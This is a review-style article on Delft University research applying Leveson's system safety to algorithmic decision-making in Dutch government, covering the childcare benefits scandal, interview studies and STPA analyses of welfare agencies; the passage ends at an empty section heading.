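# The Delft work on integral system safety for machine learning in government

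## From Leveson's system safety to government AI, up to 2022

Integral system safety is an approach to preventing harm from algorithms in government. Roel Dobbe, Jeroen Delfos and other researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have worked on it since 2022. In their view, the safety of a model used to detect benefit fraud also depends on the officials who act on its output, the organisation that employs them, and the law and politics that set their task, so nobody can judge it by studying the model alone. The concepts come from system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system and tries to keep that system out of dangerous states. Aviation and other hazardous industries have used it for decades. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a pioneer of the discipline, and Dobbe structured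 a 2022 handbook chapter on AI around seven of her lessons.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their allowance and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes. DutchNews, in *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, summarised the findings of a 2024 parliamentary inquiry. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their families, although that number does not show how many removals the debts caused. The government fell over the affair in 2021.

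The criteria by which the state now recognises victims give a good idea of how officials handled individual files. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the state secretary in charge of compensation, lists five signs that the administration treated a parent with bias: officials stopped the allowance without assessing the individual case, demanded far too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, did not ask again for missing information, or refused or cut the allowance at the slightest irregularity.

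By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the ministry's answers in the Tweede Kamer (lower house) document *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Dobbe's chapter gives an older figure of more than 26,000 families. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. There is a dispute over whether the state wronged everyone it recognised. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 people had received compensation without being victims, according to NL Times in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). These parents qualified because the administration had supposedly cut them off without a warning letter, but NRC's sources said that records of such letters had existed all along. The state secretary rejects the claim. A dispatch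 record shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. The state secretary also refuses to reassess the files, so the true number will probably stay unknown. The courts are still extending the right to claim to more people. On 25 November 2026 the Hague district court held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, Blik op nieuws reported in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

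In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority established that the tax administration had used a risk classification system, a program that singled out claims that looked risky. Dobbe (2022) recounts this in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* and adds that algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. The parliamentary inquiry found that several government services had registered nationality as a "risk factor", and the tax office admitted to extra scrutiny of 11,000 people because they held two nationalities. Dobbe concludes that AI played a "central role" in the harm, which is a stronger claim than the official record warrants. A model that helps decide whom to suspect does real damage if it flags people for their nationality, but none of the state's five criteria mentions a model. All five describe what officials did to a parent once they had the file. This does not weaken the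 larger Delft argument for looking beyond models, because a scandal caused mostly by the model would be poor evidence for that argument.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was separate from the childcare model. It was a legal instrument that the government used to build statistical risk profiles and direct investigators to possible benefit, allowance and tax fraud. In 2020 the Hague district court found that SyRI and the legislation behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court objected, among other things, that the legislation gave no information about which objective facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk. Its judgment did not cover the childcare model. Dobbe describes the two cases in adjoining sentences and then refers to "the AI system" in the singular, so a reader can easily merge them. A TU Delft article about Dobbe's research correctly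 names them as two separate examples.

### Working back from the loss

*Safety-III*, Leveson's paper on healthcare, defines a system as safe when it is free from losses that its stakeholders find unacceptable. An accident is an unplanned event that causes such a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident under worst-case outside conditions, and a safety constraint limits what the system may do so that it never enters that state. The analyst starts with the loss and works backwards to a constraint that somebody can enforce.

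In the scandal, the loss is that a family which did nothing wrong loses its home. The accident is a demand to repay years of allowance that the family was entitled to keep. The hazard is a state in which the administration can stop or reclaim money without anyone having looked at the individual case. Some families in that position avoid the loss because they have savings or a good lawyer. Leveson's own example is a hospital that gives patients the wrong medication, which often does no harm but is still a hazard the hospital has to control. This definition is practical because it focuses on what an organisation can change. A tax administration has no say over how much its clients have in the bank, but it does decide whether an official must read the file first. The safety constraint is "No stopping or reclaiming without an individual assessment", and the first of the state's five criteria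 describes a violation of it almost word for word.

Leveson attributes hazards to inadequate control, or a failure to enforce safety constraints, and denies that accidents have a root cause. Several layers of control together form the safety control structure. In government, parliament makes the law, courts and regulators check how the government applies it, ministers and managers turn it into instructions, officials decide cases, and software sorts the cases for them. Instructions travel down, and reports, complaints and appeals should travel back up. The Dutch inquiry found failure at nearly every level. Cabinet and parliament had failed, government services had acted illegally, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving the "all or nothing" approach to repayment even after its disastrous consequences were known. A fairer risk model would not have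 corrected these failures.

"Integral" here means that a single hazard analysis informs both the design of the AI system and the design of the institutions around it, as shown in a diagram that Dobbe adapts from Leveson. The analysis considers technical, human, organisational and institutional factors together, instead of leaving the law to a separate review months after the code. Dobbe illustrates the difference with predictive policing, the use of machine learning to forecast crime. Engineers can adjust such a model until its outputs pass a test for bias. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version of the model. Analysts can see this loop before anybody has built anything, but only if they look beyond the software to the police practice that produces the data.

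### Seven lessons for AI

Dobbe takes the seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and attaches to each a consequence for AI and a tool.

| Leveson's lesson | Consequence for AI | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety neither requires high reliability nor follows from it | Look for hazards in the whole system, beyond the model | Hazard analysis that covers software and institutions |
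| 2. A chain of events cannot explain an accident in a sociotechnical system | Set limits on how people and software interact | Technical, organisational, legal and cultural constraints |
| 3. Probability may not be the best way to understand risk | A low error rate guarantees nothing; spell out the unsafe situations | A process model with four control conditions |
| 4. Operator error comes from the operator's environment | Human oversight needs working conditions in which it can succeed | Shared understanding between designers, users and those affected; designs that tolerate error |
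| 5. Reliable software can be unsafe | Get the requirements right, and count suppliers and cloud platforms as part of the system | System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards |
| 6. Systems drift towards higher risk | Keep checking after the launch | Audits, investigations, reporting systems |
| 7. Blame is the enemy of safety | Ask how the whole system produced the loss | Just culture, in which people can report mistakes without fear |

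Dobbe bases the second and fourth lessons largely on two car crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla first explained the crash as a chain of events in which neither the software nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, so neither braked. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, focused instead on the car's design. It found that the car let its driver disengage for long stretches and use the automation in ways that the manufacturer warned against, and that its control system could not recognise a crossing truck. Dobbe infers from these findings that two constraints were missing. The car should have prevented long disengagement, and Tesla should have confined the vision system to situations in which its errors could do no harm.

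In the second case, from March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Most newspapers wrote about the phone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. This matters for government because legislators often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human in the loop. An official who has to approve a computer's decision under time pressure may approve it without checking, and then be blamed for it.

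Leveson holds that nearly all serious accidents involving software over some twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Programmers had correctly implemented specifications that were wrong. A fraud model that treats a second nationality as suspicious because someone specified that it should has the same flaw, which debugging would not fix.

It is unclear how far these lessons carry over to a benefits office. The worked cases of 2022 are mostly vehicles and aircraft, where a crash is hard to miss and an independent board investigates it, whereas a wrong decision on an allowance can easily go unnoticed. Dobbe gives predictive policing and the Dutch scandal a few paragraphs each as public-sector cases, so the chapter makes the transfer plausible by analogy but does not test it.

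### A reliable model that does harm, and a poor one that does less

Leveson illustrates the first lesson with an example showing that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. A gun fired in an empty desert, pointing away from the shooter, is reliable and safe. The same gun fired in a crowded mall is just as reliable but not safe.

In this invented example, a fraud model's accuracy stands in for reliability. Suppose that 100,000 households receive a benefit and 1,000 of them commit fraud. The model classifies 99% of the fraudulent households and 99% of the innocent ones correctly. It flags 990 of the fraudulent households, but also 1% of the 99,000 innocent ones, which is another 990. Half of the 1,980 flags are wrong, even though the model is right about 99% of households, because innocent households far outnumber fraudulent ones.

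The same model can do different amounts of harm depending on what the agency does with a flag. If a flag stops payments automatically, 990 innocent households lose their income. If the agency must hear from a household before stopping its payments, no innocent household loses income before it has been heard.

A much worse model, one that is right 90% of the time, would flag 900 fraudulent households and 9,900 innocent ones, so only one flag in twelve would be correct. Stopping payments automatically would then be catastrophic, but under the hearing rule, still no innocent household would lose its payments without being heard. The 99% model without the rule does harm that the 90% model with the rule does not, so in this example high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

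Accuracy still matters. The worse model sends 10,800 households to a hearing instead of 1,980, and hearings are run by the officials who rubber-stamp decisions. If a hearing goes wrong for one innocent household in ten, 99 innocent households lose their payments with the 99% model and 990 with the 90% model. The better model would also wrongly cut off 990 households if there were no hearings at all. Another drawback is that fraudulent households keep their money until their hearing.

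These last figures also bear on Leveson's third lesson. Dobbe objects that training a model on an objective makes bad outputs less likely but never rules them out. That is true, but a hearing does not rule out bad decisions either. The constraint adds a second, separate barrier and a named official who is responsible for it. How well the barrier works is still partly a question of error rates, which somebody has to measure.

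### Four conditions for control

Dobbe uses a process model to find out where barriers are missing. In this model, a controller is whoever or whatever steers a process, whether a person, an organisation or a program. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints it must enforce, the ability to act on the process, the ability to observe the state of the process, and a model of how the process behaves. A human controller who works with AI also needs a model of how the AI behaves. Dobbe briefly applies these four conditions to the childcare scandal, though some fit it better than others, and calls the scandal an example of the "sheer lack" of a process model.

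**Goal.** Dobbe finds that the system had no safeguards, which fits the case well. The tax administration pursued fraud and recovered money without any constraint that protected families from wrongful accusations. But it had not chosen its goal alone. Members of parliament had voted for the harsh laws, and the highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" reading of them. The missing constraint belonged several layers above the software and the officials who used it.

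**Action.** This condition requires that a controller be able to affect the process. Dobbe notes only that the system informed decisions, which is not a defect, and the tax administration could affect the process all too easily. If anything was missing, it was the ability to act gently. Under the fourth lesson, Dobbe includes Leveson's design principle of incremental control, which lets an operator take a small step and see its effect before taking the next. A regime that reclaims either everything or nothing does not allow this.

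On observability, Dobbe points to "illegitimate inputs". That charge is serious, but observability is about whether the controller can find out what state the process is in. A person's second nationality may be recorded accurately and still be an unlawful ground for suspicion. The government's own criteria give a better example. Officials who saw a gap in a file did not ask the parent about it, so they could not tell a forgotten form from fraud. The dispute over the warning letters shows the same weakness years later, because there was a record that a letter had been sent but no reliable knowledge of what came back.

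The system had no adequate model of the process and, in Dobbe's words, "had no idea" of what its decisions did to people. A proper model would have covered the effect of a wrong classification on a family's finances and health, and an analyst could have derived constraints from it, such as a workable way to appeal. This is a convincing prescription, but it doesn't identify who lacked the knowledge. A risk classifier never understands the effects of its decisions. The judges of the Council of State, according to the inquiry, kept to their line after the consequences had become known, so knowing about them did not change the judges' decisions. The layered control structure can represent this difference between levels better than a scheme with one controller and one model.

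Dobbe wrote the passage to illustrate a method while investigations were still under way. It works as an illustration, but it is not yet a hazard analysis of the scandal, and a closer analysis came later.

### Dobbe's own cautions

Dobbe concludes the chapter by calling it "naive" to think that the strategies apply to AI straightforwardly. Unlike an autopilot, which has a bounded job, AI systems are flexible, and they fail in ways of their own. This makes it hard to write down a sound process model or to design the institutions that should keep the system in check. Dobbe infers from this difficulty that an agency that cannot state the constraints under which a system would be safe may have learned that it should not use AI for that task.

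The other caution concerns power. System safety works with formal models, and the people who draw up a model decide what goes into it. Dobbe writes that its methods will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". This starts with the first step, which is to name the unacceptable losses. If a finance ministry names only money paid to fraudsters, then the hazard is a payment that continues until the hearing, and an analyst who follows the method correctly will arrive at the constraint that payments must stop on the first suspicion. Dobbe argues that vulnerable people should take part when an agency designs both the system and the controls around it, much as patients became central to safety work in healthcare. Dobbe does not say who should prevail when parents and the ministry disagree about what counts as a loss.

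## The interview studies of 2024

Dobbe's 2022 chapter took its detailed cases from cars and aircraft. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with Dutch professionals who use machine learning or supervise its use, to see whether the same concepts fit government work. The article gave the approach its name. Dobbe is one of its five authors. The first author, Jeroen Delfos, also works as a data scientist at the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security.

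### Twelve people and 328 quotations

The study is based on eleven interviews with twelve people at ten organisations. Six interviews were at agencies that use machine learning, including four with data scientists, and five were at agencies that supervise its use. The researchers stopped when the last interviews brought up little new. The interviewees were not experts in system safety, so the questions were broad and mostly about the risks of machine learning and ways to reduce them.

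Delfos and colleagues then coded the transcripts, labelling passages so that they could compare them. They took their first codes from Leveson's concepts, in five groups: institutional factors, technical factors, mitigation strategies, control conditions and accidents. On the first reading they added 18 codes, for a total of 41, and marked 128 quotations. After a second coder's round there were 51 codes, and a rereading with all of them produced 328 quotations. One remark could have several codes. For instance, they coded a comment that few people understand a system "from A to Z" as a lack of knowledge, as system complexity and as a problem with a control condition. Finally, they merged codes with few quotations and grouped the rest into five risk factors, the technical or institutional causes that make a system harder to control.

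Organisational complexity arises when several organisations share one process. In the joint interview, two people at a supervisory agency recalled a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions. The organisation receiving the data read it differently from the one that had issued it, so the decisions could be wrong even if every computer worked correctly. Those involved discovered the difference only when they all met.

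All the interviewees brought up the culture of their organisations, which Delfos and colleagues call an underdeveloped safety culture. One data scientist described a mistake that had caused a heavy political reaction and, four years later, still made it difficult to develop algorithms openly. Knowledge was also lacking among leaders and the officials who use the models. Agencies hire consultants to build their systems, and much of the knowledge leaves with them when the contract ends.

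Interviewees disagreed about the risk from poor data and algorithm quality. One manager at a supervisory agency doubted that things often go wrong "in the technical details", but most interviewees worried about bias or weak models. Another supervisor knew of an algorithm that was in use despite very low accuracy. The last risk factor is system complexity. Some algorithms use the output of others as input, so one bad result can cause several more.

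### From an untrained official to a wrong decision

Agencies often have an official check whether a model's output is correct before it becomes a decision. In four of the interviews, people said that an untrained official will not check the output meaningfully. In Leveson's terms, this official is a controller who lacks a model of how the process and the software behave, which is one of the four control conditions. The agency is then in a hazardous state, because a wrong output can pass the check and become a decision. If the output is wrong for a particular group, the result is discrimination, which the interviewees regarded as an accident. Other risk factors undermine other conditions. Officials who are afraid to criticise a system cannot act on what they see, and they cannot see what state a very complex system is in.

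Interviewees described this chain as ending in a loss of public trust in government. Dobbe had warned in 2022 that whoever names the losses shapes the whole analysis. Here officials named a loss to government, while the parents in the childcare scandal had lost homes and marriages.

Delfos and colleagues look at the official's surroundings before considering more training as a remedy, as Leveson would. Managers cannot reasonably say that an official knows too little until they have worked out what the job requires. Supervising an automated process also tends to demand more skill than the old job did, because the official must understand both the subject and the software. Yet agencies often adopt machine learning to save money. One supervisor described how, when a system seems to work, an organisation is tempted to replace an expensive employee with "cheap labor". An agency that does this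 weakens the human supervision it relies on. This chain of events is plausible, but the researchers put it together from separate remarks and do not follow any single case from the untrained official to the person harmed.

### Four themes that Delfos and colleagues missed

The researchers had also expected to hear about explicit safety goals and constraints, but no interviewee mentioned them. On railways, for example, one such constraint is that a passenger train cannot move while a door is open. An agency can write a comparable rule only after deciding which accidents it wants to prevent. Without that decision, its staff have trouble settling everyday trade-offs. Data scientists knew that more complex models are often more accurate but harder to explain, and they had no norm for how much explanation is enough. Another interviewee pointed out that nobody can test an algorithm for sexism without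 data on gender, which privacy rules discourage agencies from using.

Interviewees did not include systemic causes in design either. They knew that data can be biased, but they treated bias as a fault to fix in the model. In TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024), Delfos returns to Dobbe's example of policing data and traces the problem to how crime is recorded.

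There was also no worked-out safety control structure. The interviewees wanted clear responsibilities, but in the researchers' view they gave too little thought to the limits that each layer of government should impose on the layer below. Some saw citizens as controllers who could keep the government in check if it told them how it used algorithms. Delfos and colleagues consider this unrealistic because citizens have no insight into the risks and too few means to address them.

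The remaining theme is migration to higher risk, the tendency of safeguards to weaken over time under pressure for savings and speed. A model's code may stay the same while the organisation around it changes. After years without an accident, people forget why a safeguard exists and begin to skip it. Delfos and colleagues advise designers to expect this and build in controls to limit it. They also want agencies to notice when daily practice departs from the original design and check whether the old constraints still suffice.

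Delfos and colleagues use the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. A committee of the US House of Representatives blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator. The case is a good warning that a regulator can drift along with the company it supervises. It is weaker evidence for gradual migration, because the passage they quote lists several failures without showing how those failures developed over the years.

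### Advice on checklists, guidelines and transparency

People in four interviews criticised checklists. One supervisor said that because of them "people stop thinking" about safety. Leveson warns of a paperwork culture, in which an organisation puts more effort into demonstrating safety on paper than into achieving it. Pilots routinely use checklists, so the format cannot be the whole problem. The complaint is about lists that an agency fills in to show compliance, which may not mention the hazard that its own process creates. Delfos and colleagues did not compare agencies with and without checklists, and they recommend that researchers test alternatives.

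General guidelines are similarly limited because they tend to cover the model and its design phase, whereas many hazards appear only once officials start using it. The researchers therefore want agencies to keep monitoring systems in use. They also advise policymakers to treat safety as a task for the whole organisation instead of its data scientists, and to set up controls that can withstand pressure to cut costs.

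The advice on transparency is more debatable. A data scientist said that agencies that try hard to be transparent are "punished most", and Delfos and colleagues fear that disclosure rules will make organisations afraid to share their mistakes. They recommend a just culture and suggest that agencies could share their experience anonymously. But agencies that use machine learning have an interest in less exposure, and a parent suspected of fraud needs to know what the agency did, even if this embarrasses the agency.

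### The same interviews, read twice

Delfos and colleagues promise "new empirical data" in their introduction but refer to "new and existing interview data" in their conclusion. The second description is more accurate, because *Perceived challenges and opportunities of machine learning applications in governmental organisations* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2022) had already reported on eleven interviews with twelve Dutch professionals. These are almost certainly the same interviews, although the later article does not cite the earlier one. The two lists of interviewees match line by line, and some quotations recur in slightly different words, including a manager's remark about the knowledge gap between analysts and decision-makers. The two papers therefore count as one body of evidence, from interviews held before October 2022, when the researchers presented the first paper.

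The 2022 paper is useful because it took its codes from the transcripts rather than from Leveson. Only then did it sort the results into an existing framework by Bernd Wirtz and colleagues, with headings for technology, society, ethics and law. Of the 26 challenges, 22 fitted, so the same interviews suit a framework other than system safety quite well. However, two of the four that did not fit are that connected systems can set off a cascade of errors, and that the speed of machine learning makes a mistake do more damage. Both fit naturally into system safety, which is a small point in its favour that neither paper makes.

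Most of the 2024 risk factors are recognisable in the earlier list, including missing knowledge, unclear responsibility, biased data and opaque models, but safety culture is not. Perhaps Leveson's concepts helped the researchers see something they had overlooked, or perhaps the new codes led them to give scattered remarks more weight. Another possible explanation is that interviewees talked about culture when asked how to reduce risks, and the 2022 paper reported only opportunities and challenges.

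### What the interviews can support

Delfos and colleagues conclude that systems theory is "highly suitable" for analysing the safety of machine learning. They reason abductively, looking for a theory that would explain what they observed. By their own rule, an observation that contradicts the theory or fails to support it would count against their hypothesis.

It is hard to see what observation would have counted against the hypothesis. The researchers took their first codes from the theory that the interviews were meant to support. They counted remarks that matched Leveson's concepts in favour of the theory, and treated concepts that nobody mentioned as gaps in the professionals' thinking. The clearest case is that of interviewees who wanted to repair bias inside the model, a view that system safety rejects. Under the researchers' rule this should have counted against the hypothesis, but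 they listed it among the neglected themes. The codebook did grow from 23 codes to 51 during the analysis, so the interviews had some influence on it.

The evidence that the four themes are missing is weak, because the interviewer did not ask about them. The questions printed with the 2022 paper cover applications, opportunities, risks, mitigation and the role of supervisors. They don't cover which accidents an agency wants to rule out, or how its safeguards have changed over the years. Interviewees may know a good deal about a subject they don't bring up in an open interview.

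There is a simpler reason why migration to higher risk hardly came up. According to the 2022 paper by Delfos and colleagues, only one interviewee at the agencies using machine learning said that it was part of core processes. The others were still experimenting, so they could not have seen safeguards erode in systems that had hardly been used. Two remarks did describe migration, but the researchers classified them under culture and knowledge. One data scientist described the attitude "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?", and the supervisor's remark about cheap labour was about a safeguard weakened to save money.

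The study interviewed no citizens or legislators, although the theory gives legislators the highest level of control. It also interviewed no caseworkers who check a model's output, so everything it reports about their ignorance comes from data scientists, managers, supervisors and advisers. This is awkward for an approach that warns against blaming the operator.

Delfos and colleagues concede that the study is exploratory, that other interviewees might raise new points, and that the findings apply to the Netherlands at one stage of adoption. They also accept that abductive reasoning cannot show systems theory to be the best or only approach, and they recommend trying other theories. They expect system safety to be most powerful when applied to individual systems. They do not discuss the circularity of the codes or the fact that silence is weak evidence, and they regard their sample as representative.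 The study does support the more modest conclusion that Dutch professionals, when asked an open question about the risks of machine learning, often talk about the organisation around the model.

### Two systems at two banks

*Toward Sociotechnical AI* (Dobbe and Wolters, 2024) examines two systems at two Dutch banks. One helps analysts find customers whose transactions suggest money laundering, and the other selects customers to receive an email about investing. Anouk Wolters did the fieldwork in late 2021 and early 2022 for a master's thesis, *Guiding the specification of sociotechnical Machine Learning systems* (2022), which Dobbe supervised. Wolters interviewed eleven people involved with the systems and seven from regulators and civil society organisations such as Amnesty International.

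Before the interviews, Dobbe and Wolters collected 24 vulnerabilities from the literature and grouped them into eight dimensions. A vulnerability here is a shortcoming that can lead to a hazard.

| Dimension | What can go wrong | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | The requirements for the whole process are wrong or incomplete | Analysts could not follow the data scientists' technical descriptions and had to write a translation document |
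| Bias and error | The model makes mistakes, perhaps more often about some groups | A new model produced alerts without any transactions in them |
| Interpretation | People misread the output or trust it too much | A marketing analyst had to check a list of customer numbers that came without reasons |
| Performative behaviour | People change what they do because of the model | Criminals who know how a detection model works can evade it |
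| Adaptation | Staff work differently from what the designers expected | One bank put models into production that its staff hardly used |
| Dynamic change | The world or the data change after the launch | The stock market fall of March 2020 made the email model's output unusable |
| Downstream impact | Errors spread to other processes | A bank found it hard to keep track of where its departments reused model output |
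| Accountability | It is unclear who must answer for the outcome | The bank with the email model had not formally assigned responsibility for it |

The crime-detection system comes closest to government work. The law obliges banks to report unusual transactions, and the model selects people for investigation, much as a benefit-fraud model does. The bank wanted to reduce false alarms so its analysts could work more efficiently. Every false alarm also puts a customer under investigation for financial crime, but nobody in the interviews named this as a problem. This is better evidence of a missing safety goal than the silence in the government interviews, because it concerns what a real system was built to achieve.

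At the same bank, data scientists checked each other's code, and a separate team validated every model before launch. But the validation team did not ask the analysts whether they could work with the results. The bank also had strict checks for new versions of a model but no comparable checks for changes in the underlying data, which another department managed. Each department could do its job properly and still leave a gap in the control structure between them.

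The people who worked with the banks' live models readily recognised dynamic change, while most civil society representatives had never come across it. This fits the idea that people notice such changes once they have run a system for some time. Performative behaviour hardly came up at the banks, and Dobbe and Wolters allow that it may matter less there. Their interpretation of what interviewees left out is more careful than the one in the government study.

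The bank study also has weaknesses. Dobbe and Wolters started with the eight dimensions and then found that interviewees agreed with them, so "validation" is a strong word, although they also did a second analysis that began from the interviews. Neither study included interviews with people whom a model had wrongly singled out. The thesis proposes ten guidelines, which nobody has yet tested in the study's own setting or any other. Wolters was affiliated with Deeploy, a company whose platform, according to the thesis, can at least partly support five of them. Wolters's dataset *Guiding the specification of sociotechnical ML systems* (2022) contains 14 of the 18 transcripts, so readers can check much of the interview material.

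## Safety analyses of Dutch welfare agencies, 2022 to 2026

Delfos and colleagues expected system safety to be most useful for studying individual systems, which their interviews did not do. Between 2022 and 2026, other researchers at Delft tried this at Dutch welfare agencies. Three of the four studies began as master's theses, and two of those led to conference papers, one only two pages long. The fourth study, on Rotterdam, is a full-length conference paper. Dobbe supervised all three theses and co-wrote all three papers, so none of the studies tests the approach independently of its main advocate.

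### How the analysis works

Three of the four studies use Leveson's method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Segeren (2024) sets out its four steps in *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*. The analyst first names the losses, hazards and safety constraints, and then draws the control structure. Third, the analyst asks how each instruction or decision in the drawing could lead to a hazard. Leveson calls these cases unsafe control actions. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a sensible official or a correctly working program might take such an action. The reason may be missing feedback, a wrong idea of how the process works, or a target that a ministry set several layers higher up.

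A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Take an official who can stop a benefit:

- The official stops a payment that the family is entitled to, so the action itself creates the hazard.
- The official fails to stop a payment that the family will later have to repay.
- The official acts at the wrong time, for example before the family has had a chance to reply.
- The action lasts too long or ends too soon, as when the agency goes on withholding money from a family it has already cleared.

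An agency that measures only how many of its decisions are correct will miss much of this, because a correct decision can still come too late for someone to pay their rent on time.

### The Wajong and its ripple effects

The Wajong is a benefit paid by UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, to people who became ill or disabled before they turned 18, or before 30 if they were still studying or had only just stopped. Under a new law in January 2021, recipients who worked were supposed to keep at least 30 cents of every extra euro they earned. Within months, some were receiving much less than before. *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems* (Pel, 2022) reports that the Ministry of Social Affairs and UWV found about 400 people who had received too little and 300 who had received too much.

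Part of the problem was that the rules did not specify which "income" counted, so UWV applied a correction meant for reduced wages to other benefits as well. Pel treats this as a fault in the software's requirements, which would make it a good example of Leveson's point that software can follow a flawed specification perfectly. However, UWV had not said that it automated all the benefits involved, so Pel assumes that software played a role without establishing it.

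Pel mainly studies the effects at other agencies, which the thesis calls ripple effects. In an invented example, a Wajong recipient earns an extra €100 and keeps €30 of it, but the tax administration then lowers the person's rent and healthcare allowances by €25, leaving only €5. Parliament's promise then holds within the Wajong but not for the household. One recipient told Pel that a 25-hour working week had raised his income by only €9. Others described paying the same money back twice, even though each agency was applying its own rules correctly. UWV reclaimed overpaid benefits, but the tax administration had already taxed them and did not return the tax until after the end of the year.

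In a second case, a Dutch woman and her Canadian partner had applied for a residence permit for his young son. The immigration authorities stopped the procedure without the couple's knowledge and entered "code 98" in the municipal register, which marked the boy as being in the country illegally. Because other agencies read the same register, the family immediately lost its rent subsidy and was €500 a month short for five years. Pel suggests that a simple safety constraint, such as calling the family before stopping the subsidy, could have helped.

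Pel planned to use an agent-based model to study how ripple effects arise. In such a simulation, citizens, officials and programmers each follow their own rules and affect one another. Pel designed the model in pseudo-code but never built or ran it. The agencies treated many details of their work as confidential, and a UWV employee who reviewed the design thought it might be too simplified to serve its purpose. Pel agreed that in this form it could not explain how ripple effects arise. The thesis's conclusions therefore rest on documents and thirteen interviews, three of them with Wajong recipients. The tax administration and the ministry were not available for interviews.

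Pel proposes a control structure in which a citizen's income is the process to be controlled. At present each law has its own controller, and nobody monitors the laws' combined effect on a person. Pel would put the Ministry of Social Affairs above the separate agencies to keep everyone's income at or above the legal minimum. The ministry would receive monthly data on income, household and wealth, and adjust payments and repayments accordingly.

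Pel calls this design rudimentary, and it has two weaknesses. The ministry would rely on the income recorded in a government register, and code 98 had shown the danger of agencies all trusting the same incorrect register. A legal minimum is also a low threshold for safety. A Wajong recipient whom UWV underpays by €200 a month may still have an income above that minimum, and would then count as safe.

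Using a minimum settles who decides what "safe" means, a problem Pel takes seriously. Nobody disputes that two aircraft should not collide, but a working person who gains €9 may simply be getting what several laws together prescribe. Pel concedes that some readers will see this as a feature of the law rather than an accident. The minimum gives Pel a standard that parliament has already set. Pel also acknowledges the problem of hindsight, since an analyst can call a rule or an official's assumption "wrong" only after seeing how it turned out.

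### Inside the childcare benefits scandal

Hindsight matters even more for the childcare benefits scandal, because its outcome is well known. *Controlling the Point of Emergence*, a master's thesis by Enbergs (2024), applied STPA to the part of the tax administration that paid the allowances. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, a two-page follow-up paper by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025), describes three mechanisms and takes much of its factual material from a 2021 report by the accounting firm PwC.

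The tax administration kept a central database of risk signals, which were notes about signs that a person might have committed fraud. Several divisions could add and change these signals, each under its own standards. A caseworker who opened a file could not find out who had entered or changed a signal, or whether anyone had acted on it. As the divisions' procedures diverged, the data became worse, and so did the decisions officials based on them.

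The administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Any new signal about someone on the list went through a risk model, which flagged it for a manual check. Until 2019 the administration also used data from the list to train and test these models. Being on the list therefore led to more checks, which led to more findings of fraud, some of them incorrect. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years, a clear case of a control action that lasts too long.

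An invented example shows why such a loop is hard for the administration to notice. Suppose 1,000 parents are on the list and 1,000 similar parents are not, and 50 in each group have made a mistake. Officials check everyone on the list and find all 50 mistakes, but they check only 100 of the others and find five. A model trained on these findings will rate people on the list as ten times as risky, although both groups made the same number of mistakes. The administration could have noticed this by counting mistakes per check, which gives 5% for both groups.

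The remaining mechanism involved a checkbox called "1x1", which the administration ticked by default for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return. A tick meant that somebody still had to assess the case. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and thought it marked proven fraud, so people lost their right to a payment plan suited to their circumstances. No improvement to a model would have prevented this. Of the mechanisms, only the monitoring list involves a model, which is a further reason to doubt that AI played a central role.

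Enbergs and colleagues go too far when they say that the case demonstrates how well STPA identifies such problems. PwC had already documented the list and the checkbox, and they do not say how many families each mechanism harmed. Still, an analyst would not have needed to know about any victims to find these mechanisms. A careful drawing of the control structure would show two divisions editing the same record under different rules, a list that feeds the model that checks the people on it, and a checkbox that two offices read differently. The hindsight objection is weaker here than against a judgement that some policy was mistaken.

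In the thesis, Enbergs derives six main safety constraints. So that an agency can notice when it is about to violate one, Enbergs proposes writing down the assumptions behind the constraints and watching for signs that they no longer hold. For the checkbox, the assumption would be that everyone who sees "1x1" knows what it means, and the agency could test this by occasionally asking debt collectors. Enbergs suggests using audits, red and blue teams (one group attacks a process and another defends it) and dummy data to check assumptions while a system is running. If an assumption fails, the agency should be able to supervise critical steps more closely, pay special attention to groups at risk or return to an earlier base model. Enbergs evaluated these proposals only in a workshop and calls for studies that measure whether they work.

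### Disagreement about safety at UWV and SVB

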